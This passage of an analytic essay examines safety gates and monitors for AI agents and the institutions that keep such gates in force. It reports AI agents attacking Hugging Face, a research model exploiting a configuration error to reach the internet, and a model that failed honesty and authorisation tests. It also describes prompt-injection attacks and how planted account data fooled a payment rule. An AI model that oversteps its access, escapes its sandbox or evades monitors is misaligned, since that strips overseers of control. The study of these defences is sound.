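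Zhong and colleagues instead propose postponing most decisions until the agent has finished. Their file system, YoloFS, holds all the agent's changes in a temporary area. The agent can inspect and undo the effects of each command, and the user reviews the remaining changes before they become permanent. In 11 tasks where a routine-looking command secretly destroyed files, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it considered the changes normal, and only the user's final review could have caught them. Nobody has tested how carefully users would review the changes. They may take some care, since the review resembles a plan more than a single command, and users do reject plans.

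A password leak can't be undone, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads files in sensitive places. On 112 simple file tasks, it averaged 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code's ordinary prompts, and the agent completed about as many tasks with either.

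## How often formal gates reject good work, and how to reduce it

A formal gate can block or delay work people need, even though it doesn't tire the way people answering approval prompts do. Published results range from no false rejections to alarms on nearly a third of harmless runs, partly because researchers measured different things.

### What the measurements count

A formal gate can block or delay good work in three ways. Its rules may forbid a safe output because they are crude or wrongly written. The checker may fail to find a proof for an output that does meet the specification. And every output has to wait for the check, including those that pass.

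The false rejection rate also depends on the unit of measurement. A gate that rejects few actions can still interrupt many runs when tasks are long, so a rate per run can't be compared directly with a rate per action. Other studies count the tasks that an AI agent completes with the gate in place, so a false rejection doesn't affect their results if the agent finds another way to complete the task.

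### Alarms on 29.3 percent of harmless runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed recorded runs of AI agents through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against formal rules about order and time. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money.

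The recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks, sometimes with an attacker's instructions hidden in the data. At least one rule fired in 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 22 to 38 percent. Nobody reran the agents with the gate in place, so it is unknown how many of these alarms would have made a task fail. The rules fired in only 70.1 percent of the successful attacks.

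The monitors' rules depended on approvals, but none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained one, because the user sends only one message, at the start. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, as a keyword list would have. In banking, where the task is often to move money, they flagged 79.2 percent of harmless runs. By contrast, in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose agents must ask before changing anything, 52.5 percent of recorded runs contain explicit permission before the change. The 29.3 percent figure is thus a poor guide to how a formal gate would perform with proper records.

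Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule that uses more of the record. It allows a transfer only to a payee who has appeared in earlier account data:

$$\Box\,\forall p\,\bigl(\mathrm{transfer}(p)\rightarrow\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{known}(p)\bigr)$$

Here $\Box$ means "at every point in the run" and $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier point". Compared with the general payment rule, the new rule cut alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. An attacker could also defeat the new rule by planting one line that looked like account data. This worked on 94 percent of the runs the rule had flagged. The researchers closed that gap without causing more alarms by trusting only data that answered a lookup the agent had made.

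### Fast gates built from written policies

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a written policy into a gate. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the policy and proposes rules built from a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary code then checks the rules. While the agent works, the gate decides on each action in microseconds without using a language model. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that uses a language model to check every action that changes something, the average task took 74 percent longer.

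In a simulation of airline customer service, the gate cut the share of such actions that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. The agent also became more likely to complete the same task several times in a row.

Even very simple gates can raise task success. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four short checks for the same airline benchmark. GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, completed 29.6 percent of tasks without them and 42.0 percent with them, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain. The airline's software would cancel a non-refundable booking at the agent's request, which ruined the task without producing an error message. A gate that blocked the cancellation gave the agent another chance to complete the task correctly.

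These gates helped because the agents broke the rules so often. If 66 percent of actions are violations, about 97 percent of the hypothetical gate's blocks are correct even with its 5 percent false rejection rate, compared with 1.9 percent at the hazard rate assumed earlier. Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on a retail benchmark whose software already refuses most forbidden changes. Task success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, which could be due to chance, though one gate contained an error that blocked corrected attempts.

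### How a test can find no false rejections

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites the 29.3 percent figure but reports no false rejections for one of its own gates. It studies what happens when a database record changes after an agent has planned an action. A version check blocks the action if the record has changed at all. A predicate check blocks it only if the facts that made the action safe no longer hold. In 1,600 harmless cases, the version check blocked 80 percent and the predicate check blocked none.

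The zero follows from the test's design, because the researchers classed a change as harmless if the safety condition still held afterwards, and the predicate check tests that same condition. The 80 percent also depends on their choice of cases, because the version check blocks an action exactly when the record's version has advanced. The comparison shows that the predicate check can allow actions after harmless changes when the version check would block them, but neither number predicts a rejection rate in ordinary use. When the researchers added five hazards that the condition did not cover, all five got through the predicate check.

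In *Tether* (2026), Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues built a gate that runs each of a coding agent's commands in an isolated copy of the file system, observes which files and network addresses the command uses, and keeps the changes only if a formal policy allows them. The gate wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 percent) and stopped all 344 attacks.

Both results cover only runs whose actions the gate can model. The researchers had also refined the policy using benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much, so the false rejection rate on unfamiliar work could well be higher. They warn that most of the gate's blocks will be false if attacks are rare.

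On the same runs, the default version of Claude Code's auto mode had a false-positive rate of 9.7 percent and missed 8.4 percent of the attacks. When Sistla and colleagues gave it their policy as text, its false-positive rate fell to 3.5 percent, lower than Tether's, but it missed nearly 11 percent of the attacks.

### When the checker finds no proof

The gates discussed so far check fairly simple conditions while the agent works, so they rarely have to search for a proof. A gate that requires a proof for each new program is more likely to return an unknown verdict. The rate at which AI systems can write code together with a machine-checked proof is a rough guide to how often this would happen.

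Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs that provably met them. The models solved 82 percent of the problems in Dafny, which leaves much of the proof to an automated solver. They solved 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof. The problem sets differed, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

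Those figures date from 2025, and models were improving quickly. On an older test of Dafny proofs, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. A failure can also mean that the program was wrong, in which case the gate should reject it. But even if a prover failed on only 4 percent of safe outputs, about 400 of them a day would reach the hypothetical gate without a proof, and a gate that fails closed would block them all.

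### Lost tasks

For gates on AI agents, the most practical measure is how many harmless tasks the agent still completes. CaMeL (2025) tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what an agent may do with it. Yu and colleagues reported that CaMeL reduced task success by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Progent, a later gate, has a language model write new rules for each request. The Progent paper reported a small loss in task success, but Yu and colleagues found a larger one when they ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model.

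| Gate and test | Tasks completed without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, headline result | 84% | 77% |
| Progent, its developers' test | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Progent, tested by Yu and colleagues on banking | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, same banking test | 79.2% | 70.8% |

The banking test had only 16 tasks, so the difference between Progent and NOMOS could be due to chance, and Yu and colleagues were comparing their own gate with a competitor. Their gate did much worse on tasks in a workplace chat program. One rule never fired because it checked for a detail that the chat tools don't use. After an automatic repair replaced it with a broader rule, executed attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but completed harmless tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. The broader rule required the user to have named the target of an action, but many legitimate tasks involve finding the target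 by reading messages.

### Remedies that keep the guarantee

**Checking the policy in advance.** Some rules block work without protecting anything, and their owners can find many of them before the gate goes live. The retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. Yu and colleagues' code found this deadlock by comparing the rule with the list of tools, and exempted the two tools. Such checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the proposed airline rules and 13 percent of the retail ones.

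Yu and colleagues also run new rules on recordings of the agent working without a gate. A telephone company's customer service policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the language model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from runs that had ended successfully.

Somebody has to write the list of conditions for each kind of work in advance, and three customer-service domains needed 34 conditions. The checks also examine rules one at a time, so two rules that work separately can still deadlock each other.

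Proofs about a policy don't necessarily help with false rejections. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of Tether's policy, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. All seven describe things that must never happen, so a policy that blocked everything would also satisfy them. To catch false rejections, the policy's owners would also have to prove or test that the gate allows the work people need.

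A gate can reuse earlier proofs if the program is divided into modules, each with a precise description of the behavior other modules can rely on. A change inside one module then need not invalidate the proofs of the rest. If an AI system edits one of twenty equally difficult modules without changing that behavior, the checker has about a twentieth of the work it would have in checking the whole program. However, engineers must write the descriptions, and the gate must make sure that each stored proof belongs to the exact code in use.

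In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) take reuse further by proving the gate itself correct once. They treat the AI system as a source of arbitrary actions and prove that the software between it and the outside world lets through only effects that the policy permits. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it still holds when the model is replaced. It also covers every action the software can receive, so individual actions don't need new proofs. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. This removes most of the delay and the missing proofs, but the gate will still block useful work that the policy forbids.

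If a gate returns the reason for a rejection, the AI system can repair its output and submit it again. A checker can return the run that broke the rule (a counterexample), while simpler gates return the rule that the action broke. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, success on the tasks where a gate intervened rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent, but the researchers didn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the block. The agent sometimes failed to use the explanation, and in one task it kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

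Repeated attempts are safe only if the gate is sound. If a gate misses a share $m$ of hazards and an agent can submit $k$ independent versions of a dangerous output, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

If a gate misses 1 percent of bad submissions, 20 independent attempts have an 18 percent chance of getting at least one past it. Even with a sound gate, repeated attempts may turn up something that the specification should have forbidden but didn't.

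In one banking task, a false rejection can lead to an accepted action without any change to the rule. The rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history.

1. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file.
2. The agent reads the file, finds an account number and proposes the payment.
3. The gate finds the number neither in the user's messages nor in the transaction history. It refuses and returns the rule.
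4. The agent can't get past this by claiming that the user approved, because the gate ignores the agent's own statements. It asks the user for the account number.
5. The user checks the bill and types the number. The gate records it, and the agent's original payment now passes.

In Yu and colleagues' test, the attempt ended at the third step because the AgentDojo user can't reply. The benchmark therefore counted the task as failed, though a real user might have needed only a minute to respond. The refusal was also reasonable, since in some of the attacks on this task a hidden instruction supplied the attacker's account number. The repair still depends on how well the user checks the number, because someone who copies it from a forged bill would satisfy the rule and pay the attacker.

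**Altering the action as little as possible.** For machines, a gate can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. In the notation used earlier for the Simplex architecture, if the AI system proposes action $a$ in state $x$, a safety filter chooses the action $b$ that solves

$$\min_b\ \lVert a-b\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x,b)\subseteq R.$$

If an AI system requests 5 kilowatts from a battery that can safely supply 3, the filter limits it to 3. Most of the intended work still gets done, and the safety guarantee holds as long as the model of the battery is right.

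The method requires a calculation at every step, and the result can be safe but wasteful. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, tested a filter that accepted every safe step of a plan for running a battery, regardless of cost. It broke no limits, but operation cost about 45 percent more than with a trusted solver. The method also needs a meaningful way to measure the distance between actions. A slightly smaller payment to the wrong account is no safer, and there may be no useful "nearest safe version" of a DNA sequence.

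**Committing part of a plan.** A gate doesn't have to reject a whole plan because of one bad step. In Zhou and colleagues' system, an AI system drafts several steps, and a verifier simulates them until it reaches one that breaks a limit. The system then carries out the longest safe part that also passes a cost check:

$$g+\hat V(s')\le\hat V(s)+\tau\,\lvert\hat V(s)\rvert.$$

Here $g$ is the cost of the accepted steps, $\hat V(s)$ and $\hat V(s')$ are the estimated costs of finishing the job from the states before and after them, and $\tau$ is the extra cost the owner will tolerate. If no part of the draft passes, a slower trusted solver chooses the next action.

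In a power plant scheduling problem, this made the average run 2.96 times as fast as using the solver at every step, and raised operating cost by 2.1 percent. Total computing time fell by only about half, because some runs gained much more than others. The system never broke a limit, even with a language model whose own battery plans broke limits in 98 percent of runs. When the researchers designed an AI system to attack the verifier, the solver took over at every step, so the attacker could waste time but not cause a violation. The owner needs both an exact model of the limits and a solver that can always find a safe action. Power companies may have these, but most users of coding agents do not.

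### Remedies that narrow the guarantee

An owner can also limit the gate to actions with serious consequences. This is sensible when the rule was never meant to cover other actions. For example, Yu and colleagues' language model generated a rule that would have required the user's confirmation even to look up a flight. Their code restricted the rule to actions that change something.

But low-consequence actions can be part of a dangerous sequence. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 17 involved commands that searched through many files, including secret ones. If Tether stopped checking and tracking what the agent reads, it might avoid those 17 false rejections and block only 3.6 percent of harmless runs. But it would then have no record of whether the agent had seen a secret before sending a message, so the guarantee against leaks would fail.

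Owners can also remove rules that cause trouble, and Reddy and colleagues' data show how easily this could go wrong. Their check on baggage changes blocked 42 actions, of which 40 were correct, and removing it raised task success by 3 percentage points. A check on changes to the number of passengers blocked nine actions, all of them violations, and removing it raised task success by 4 points. That difference may be due to chance, but an owner who looked only at completed tasks would remove both checks instead of improving the baggage rule and keeping the passenger check.

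### Fast gates and simple properties

The fastest gates check simple facts in structured data, such as whether a booking is refundable, an account is known, or a file is secret. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the predicate check took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, including the database write. That speed is little help in estimating how long it would take to prove something about a disease or a power grid.

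Many hazards also depend on what a text means. When Kekatos and colleagues applied their general rules to a benchmark with many cases of bad advice, misinformation and leaked private information, the rules flagged only 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 22 to 28 percent of the runs in their two benchmarks require interpreting content, which no formal monitor can do. Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness from their guarantee.

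There is less evidence about the physical world. Zhou and colleagues' energy problems have limits that engineers can write as equations. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on robot actions only in simulation, where it intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. None of these studies measures false rejections under a specification that limits the risk of disease, like the one at the imaginary DNA laboratory. To measure those, researchers would need a large set of sequences that biologists already know are safe, including the unusual ones that the laboratory most wants to make.

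## Institutions meant to keep a gate in force

An organisation can make a gate harder to weaken by changing who may open it, or what opening it costs that person. Suppose again that releasing a safe output gains the decision-maker $B$, releasing a hazard costs them $L$, and a share $v$ of blocks are real hazards. If opening the gate also costs them $c$ in effort, delay or reputation, it pays when

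$$vL+c<(1-v)B.$$

Suppose that, at the hypothetical gate with 5 percent false rejections, a hazard would harm a manager ten times as much as a safe output would benefit them. The manager then gains by opening the gate unless $c$ is more than about 0.79 times $B$. An institution can raise $c$, or it can give the decision to someone for whom $B$ is close to zero. But someone who gains nothing from a release has no reason to open the gate even after a false rejection, and a gate that never opens may not stay in force for long.

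### NASA's technical authority

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators wanted to stop the people who needed the shuttle to fly from waiving its technical requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for those requirements and have the sole power to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

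The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a safety culture at NASA straining to hold together what remained of a once robust programme. The Board had expected a vigorous safety organisation, because the Rogers Commission had criticised NASA's "silent safety" system 17 years earlier. A follow-up report by NASA stated that the agency's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

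NASA adopted the idea but had trouble making it work. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) describes full implementation as the biggest challenge facing Rex Geveden, then the chief engineer. The new arrangement did shorten the route for concerns, which had previously gone through several layers of management. Even the least influential employee was now at most two steps from Geveden.

After about a year, under a new administrator, NASA changed the design. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three kinds of technical authority, for engineering, safety and health, held by selected individuals at different levels, and presents this as implementing the board's recommendation. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a set of training slides, gives past production pressure as one reason for technical authority. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, the authority passes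 from the administrator through the chief engineer and other senior officials to the directors of NASA's centers, who delegate it further.

This version keeps reviewers close to the work, but it is less independent than the body the board proposed. A center director has responsibilities besides technical requirements. The technical and programme lines of authority also both lead to the administrator, who is responsible for the agency's schedule as well as its safety.

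NASA has at least kept the arrangement after reviewing its cost and efficiency. The review began in February 2017, and senior managers discussed its options in April 2018 (NASA, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018). They directed no change to the structure or scope of technical authority (NASA, *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan*, 2018).

NASA also kept a gate closed in August 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule had taken two astronauts to the International Space Station, but some of its thrusters had failed on the way. Boeing argued the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA's managers decided they did not understand the thruster problem well enough, and sent the capsule back empty. It landed safely. The astronauts, who had expected to stay about eight days, returned in a SpaceX capsule after about nine months.

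NASA demanded proof of safety in that case, something its managers had failed to do before Challenger. The refusal had large, visible drawbacks, and the safe landing could make it look unnecessary, though one safe landing is little evidence about the risk. Technical authority may have helped NASA refuse, but NASA also had another capsule available, so refusing did not strand the crew permanently.

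### The submarine safety programme

The US Navy's best-known safety gate, the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE), followed the loss of the submarine Thresher, which sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 men aboard. The Navy set up the program two months later, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains its ships.

The builders of the submarine Thresher followed exacting standards for its nuclear power plant but treated the design criteria for other parts as goals. Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* reports testimony from the head of the court of inquiry that workers could take liberties with those other parts to finish on time. The written specifications for nuclear and non-nuclear parts were fairly similar, so custom had weakened the gate for the non-nuclear parts.

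SUBSAFE covers the structures and systems that keep water out of a submarine or let it recover from flooding. Three parties share power over certification: the manager of the submarine programme, a technical authority and a safety and quality organisation. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that, as the official in charge of ship design and engineering, he was the authority for the programme's technical requirements. A programme manager who wants an exception therefore has to persuade someone who does not run the programme.

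Auditors on a separate staff also examine each submarine before certification and inspect the shipyards' procedures. If workers later open a certified system, they must follow controls designed to keep the certification valid. A bypass during maintenance therefore leaves a record, and somebody must restore the protection.

NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) compared the agency's methods with the Navy's. It identified clear and achievable requirements, few waivers and independent checks as key attributes of the submarine programme. NASA completed the report about six weeks before Columbia broke up. NASA's engineers had a good description of the remedy, but this did not change how managers treated foam.

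Making rules achievable deserves as much attention as the separation of powers. If a rule blocks ordinary work every week, a technical authority must either grant waivers routinely or stop the work. SUBSAFE avoids much of this problem by applying strict rules only to a limited set of parts whose failure could sink the submarine.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees. These employees acted for the regulator, but Boeing paid them and their managers had a schedule to meet.

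Delegation made sense because the FAA did not have enough engineers to check every detail of a new aircraft, and Boeing's engineers knew the design better. But a U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that the arrangement had weakened oversight. The committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

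Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor and that Boeing had made more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the software. The FAA's own staff decided to leave it out of the pilots' manuals, so independence alone would not have fixed the problem. An independent reviewer also needs a way to find out what the company has not disclosed.

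In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who represents it and barred companies from interfering with those representatives. After the crashes, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA can compare the aircraft Boeing certifies with those it certifies itself, and it can withdraw Boeing's permission again.

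### How much such small records prove

Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy had not lost a certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years. The Navy lost the Scorpion in 1968, but that submarine was not certified, and experts still dispute why it sank.

A record of no losses in 50 years is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an underlying rate as high as one loss every 17 years. Before Thresher, the Navy had operated nuclear submarines for about nine years. If losses had continued at one every nine years, the chance of none in the next 50 would have been about 0.4 percent. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because the earlier rate rests on one loss. The Navy created the programme because of that loss, so the period before it was bound to look dangerous. Submarine design and training also improved.

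The shuttle's record after Columbia is even less informative. It flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. If the risk had stayed at the earlier average of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{113}\right)^{22}\approx 0.68.$$

The board's reforms could have worked well or done nothing, and the flight record would probably have looked the same.

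Delegation can't by itself explain the 737 MAX crashes either, since Boeing had used delegated certification on aircraft with good safety records. Documents and testimony from these cases show who could grant exceptions and what pressure those people faced. It is reasonable to infer that removing their dependence on the schedule would give them one less reason to grant an exception, but the records can't establish how many accidents this would prevent.

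### Permission that expires

Some institutions allow a bypass but limit how long it can last. An airliner may fly with certain equipment broken if its minimum equipment list permits it, which lets the airline keep its schedule. In the United States, most listed items must be repaired within 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on their category. Until then, the crew may have to take precautions, such as avoiding certain weather, and the captain can still refuse to fly.

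Nuclear power plants have a similar rule. Under the standard American rules for one common type of reactor, a plant with one emergency diesel generator out of service has 72 hours to restore it before operators must start shutting down. Some plants have permission for a longer period. If the fault raises the accident rate from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_1$, running for time $T$ adds a risk of roughly

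$$(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)T.$$

Suppose the fault raises the rate from 1 to 5 accidents per 100,000 years. Operating with the fault for three days would add a risk of about one in 3 million, while a year would add one in 25,000. A time limit therefore works well when the extra risk is known to be small and the repair is feasible, but badly when the verdict is unknown, because nobody then knows $\lambda_1$.

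A limit on each bypass also doesn't limit the total time spent in bypass. If the generator fails ten times a year for three days each time, the plant spends about 8 percent of the year without it. American plants must therefore also monitor how reliable and available such equipment is over time.

Emergency access is more suitable when waiting even an hour could be dangerous. Many hospital record systems let a doctor open a restricted record immediately, but log the doctor's name and send the case for review. Software companies keep similar emergency accounts for administrators. Emergency access would also suit urgent prescriptions like those the warfarin block delayed, or an administrator who has to delete a broken check to get a cluster working again, as long as the access expires and someone else confirms that the check is back.

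The later review deters doctors from misusing emergency access. If they use it hundreds of times a day and a reviewer reads five cases, the log will be complete, but a doctor who makes a bad decision will be very unlikely to face consequences.

Error budgets, which Google's reliability engineers popularised, limit failures instead of individual exceptions. If a service must work 99.9 percent of the time, it can be down for 43 minutes in 30 days. Developers may release new features until they use up this allowance. They then stop all releases except urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. This gives developers who want to release quickly a reason to care about reliability.

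This arrangement gives whoever owns the schedule some reason to defend the gate. But managers can still lower the target or make an exception for an important launch. An error budget also works only when failures are frequent and measurable, so it would be no use for a hazard that occurs once in ten years or kills thousands the first time.

An organisation could instead limit the number of overrides. At the imaginary DNA laboratory, a safety officer might release at most ten sequences a month that the verifier could not prove safe. After reaching that limit, the laboratory would have to improve the verifier or simplify its designs. This is less fragile than waiting for harm, though a tired safety officer could still release a dangerous sequence within the limit.

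### AI developers and their own promises

AI developers usually control both the safety gate and the schedule. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules for when it may develop and release more capable models, and dropped a commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Because Anthropic removed the commitment in advance, it did not have to override it in a particular case, but the change drew public criticism.

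The usual defence of weakening a gate is that if one careful company pauses, less careful competitors take the lead. That could be true, and the pause might then increase the overall risk. But the argument applies to almost any costly gate that a company adopts alone, and it is most persuasive when the gate is about to block something valuable. If a company accepts it as a reason to break its promise to keep a gate, the promise offers little protection in a race.

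OpenAI paused some work in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. In research, it stopped its models from running code or using tools with internet access, then let workloads resume one at a time, giving priority to safety research. In mid-August, many workloads were still waiting for stricter security.

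OpenAI also adopted a rule for alarms about its models' behaviour. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The weak point is that the research team, which wants the run to continue, helps decide whether the alarm is false.

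OpenAI reported that the gate brought great cost and delays to its frontier research, and estimated that monitoring used extra computing equal to about 20 percent of what it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts' estimates that investigating the attack had cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing alone.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI made the restart depend on a test, but it designed the test itself and decided that the result was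 good enough.

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

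The release gate stayed in force for about seven weeks despite strong commercial pressure. Replacing a model that fails a test with a new version is how a gate should work, if the new version passes the same test. Readers would need both models' results against an unchanged threshold to tell whether OpenAI repaired the model or relaxed its standard.

The timing of these decisions is a reason for caution, because OpenAI made them soon after a public failure, when another incident would have been especially damaging. According to Warwick, the Columbia board had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance". Similar decisions will be harder for OpenAI after a long period without an incident.

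### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could discourage companies from weakening a gate by telling the public when they do. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the company during development, as happened in the Hugging Face attack.

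As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Both companies were reasonably concerned about trade secrets, but the same information can be necessary for judging a model's risks.

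Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a more restricted arrangement that OpenAI had already tried with METR and Redwood Research in the summer.

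| Arrangement in 2026 | Staff and scope | What the evaluator may publish | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each for three weeks | A broad summary; they could not disclose OpenAI's redactions | Company staff accompanied them, and their devices stayed on site |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Its findings, without a company veto; it can publicly dispute redactions | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
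| SecureBio at Anthropic, October | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves | A narrow investigation |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months | Two reports; it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to in depth |

As reported, these arrangements give evaluators the right to inspect and to publish their findings, but not a safety veto. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can make it harder for the company to release the model quietly, but the company can still release it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

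METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed month, and the review was not tied to a launch. A periodic review is less likely to delay a particular product, so fewer people have a reason to rush it, but its findings may arrive after a release.

Audit laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, can make audits mandatory, which would be stronger than the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. But an audit law keeps a gate in force only if unfavorable findings have consequences. If the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and may release the model after a critical report, the law mainly raises the reputational part of $c$.

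A court could raise $L$ instead. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". These are allegations, and a lawsuit comes after the harm, but the prospect of one gives managers a reason to avoid another incident.

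### Isolation, capture and blame for delay

The case against independent reviewers is that they know too little, depend too much on the organisation they review, or get blamed for every delay.

Isolation from the systems under review is a real danger for evaluators. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). NASA responded to isolation by spreading technical authority among the people who know the systems. Embedding evaluators in AI companies follows the same reasoning.

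Critics say that OpenAI's new safety programme doesn't go far enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to speak to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but judged that it gave less access than promised.

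Informal conversations matter because employees can tell an evaluator what to look for. Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the three said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would leave an evaluator less informed even if its written rights stayed the same.

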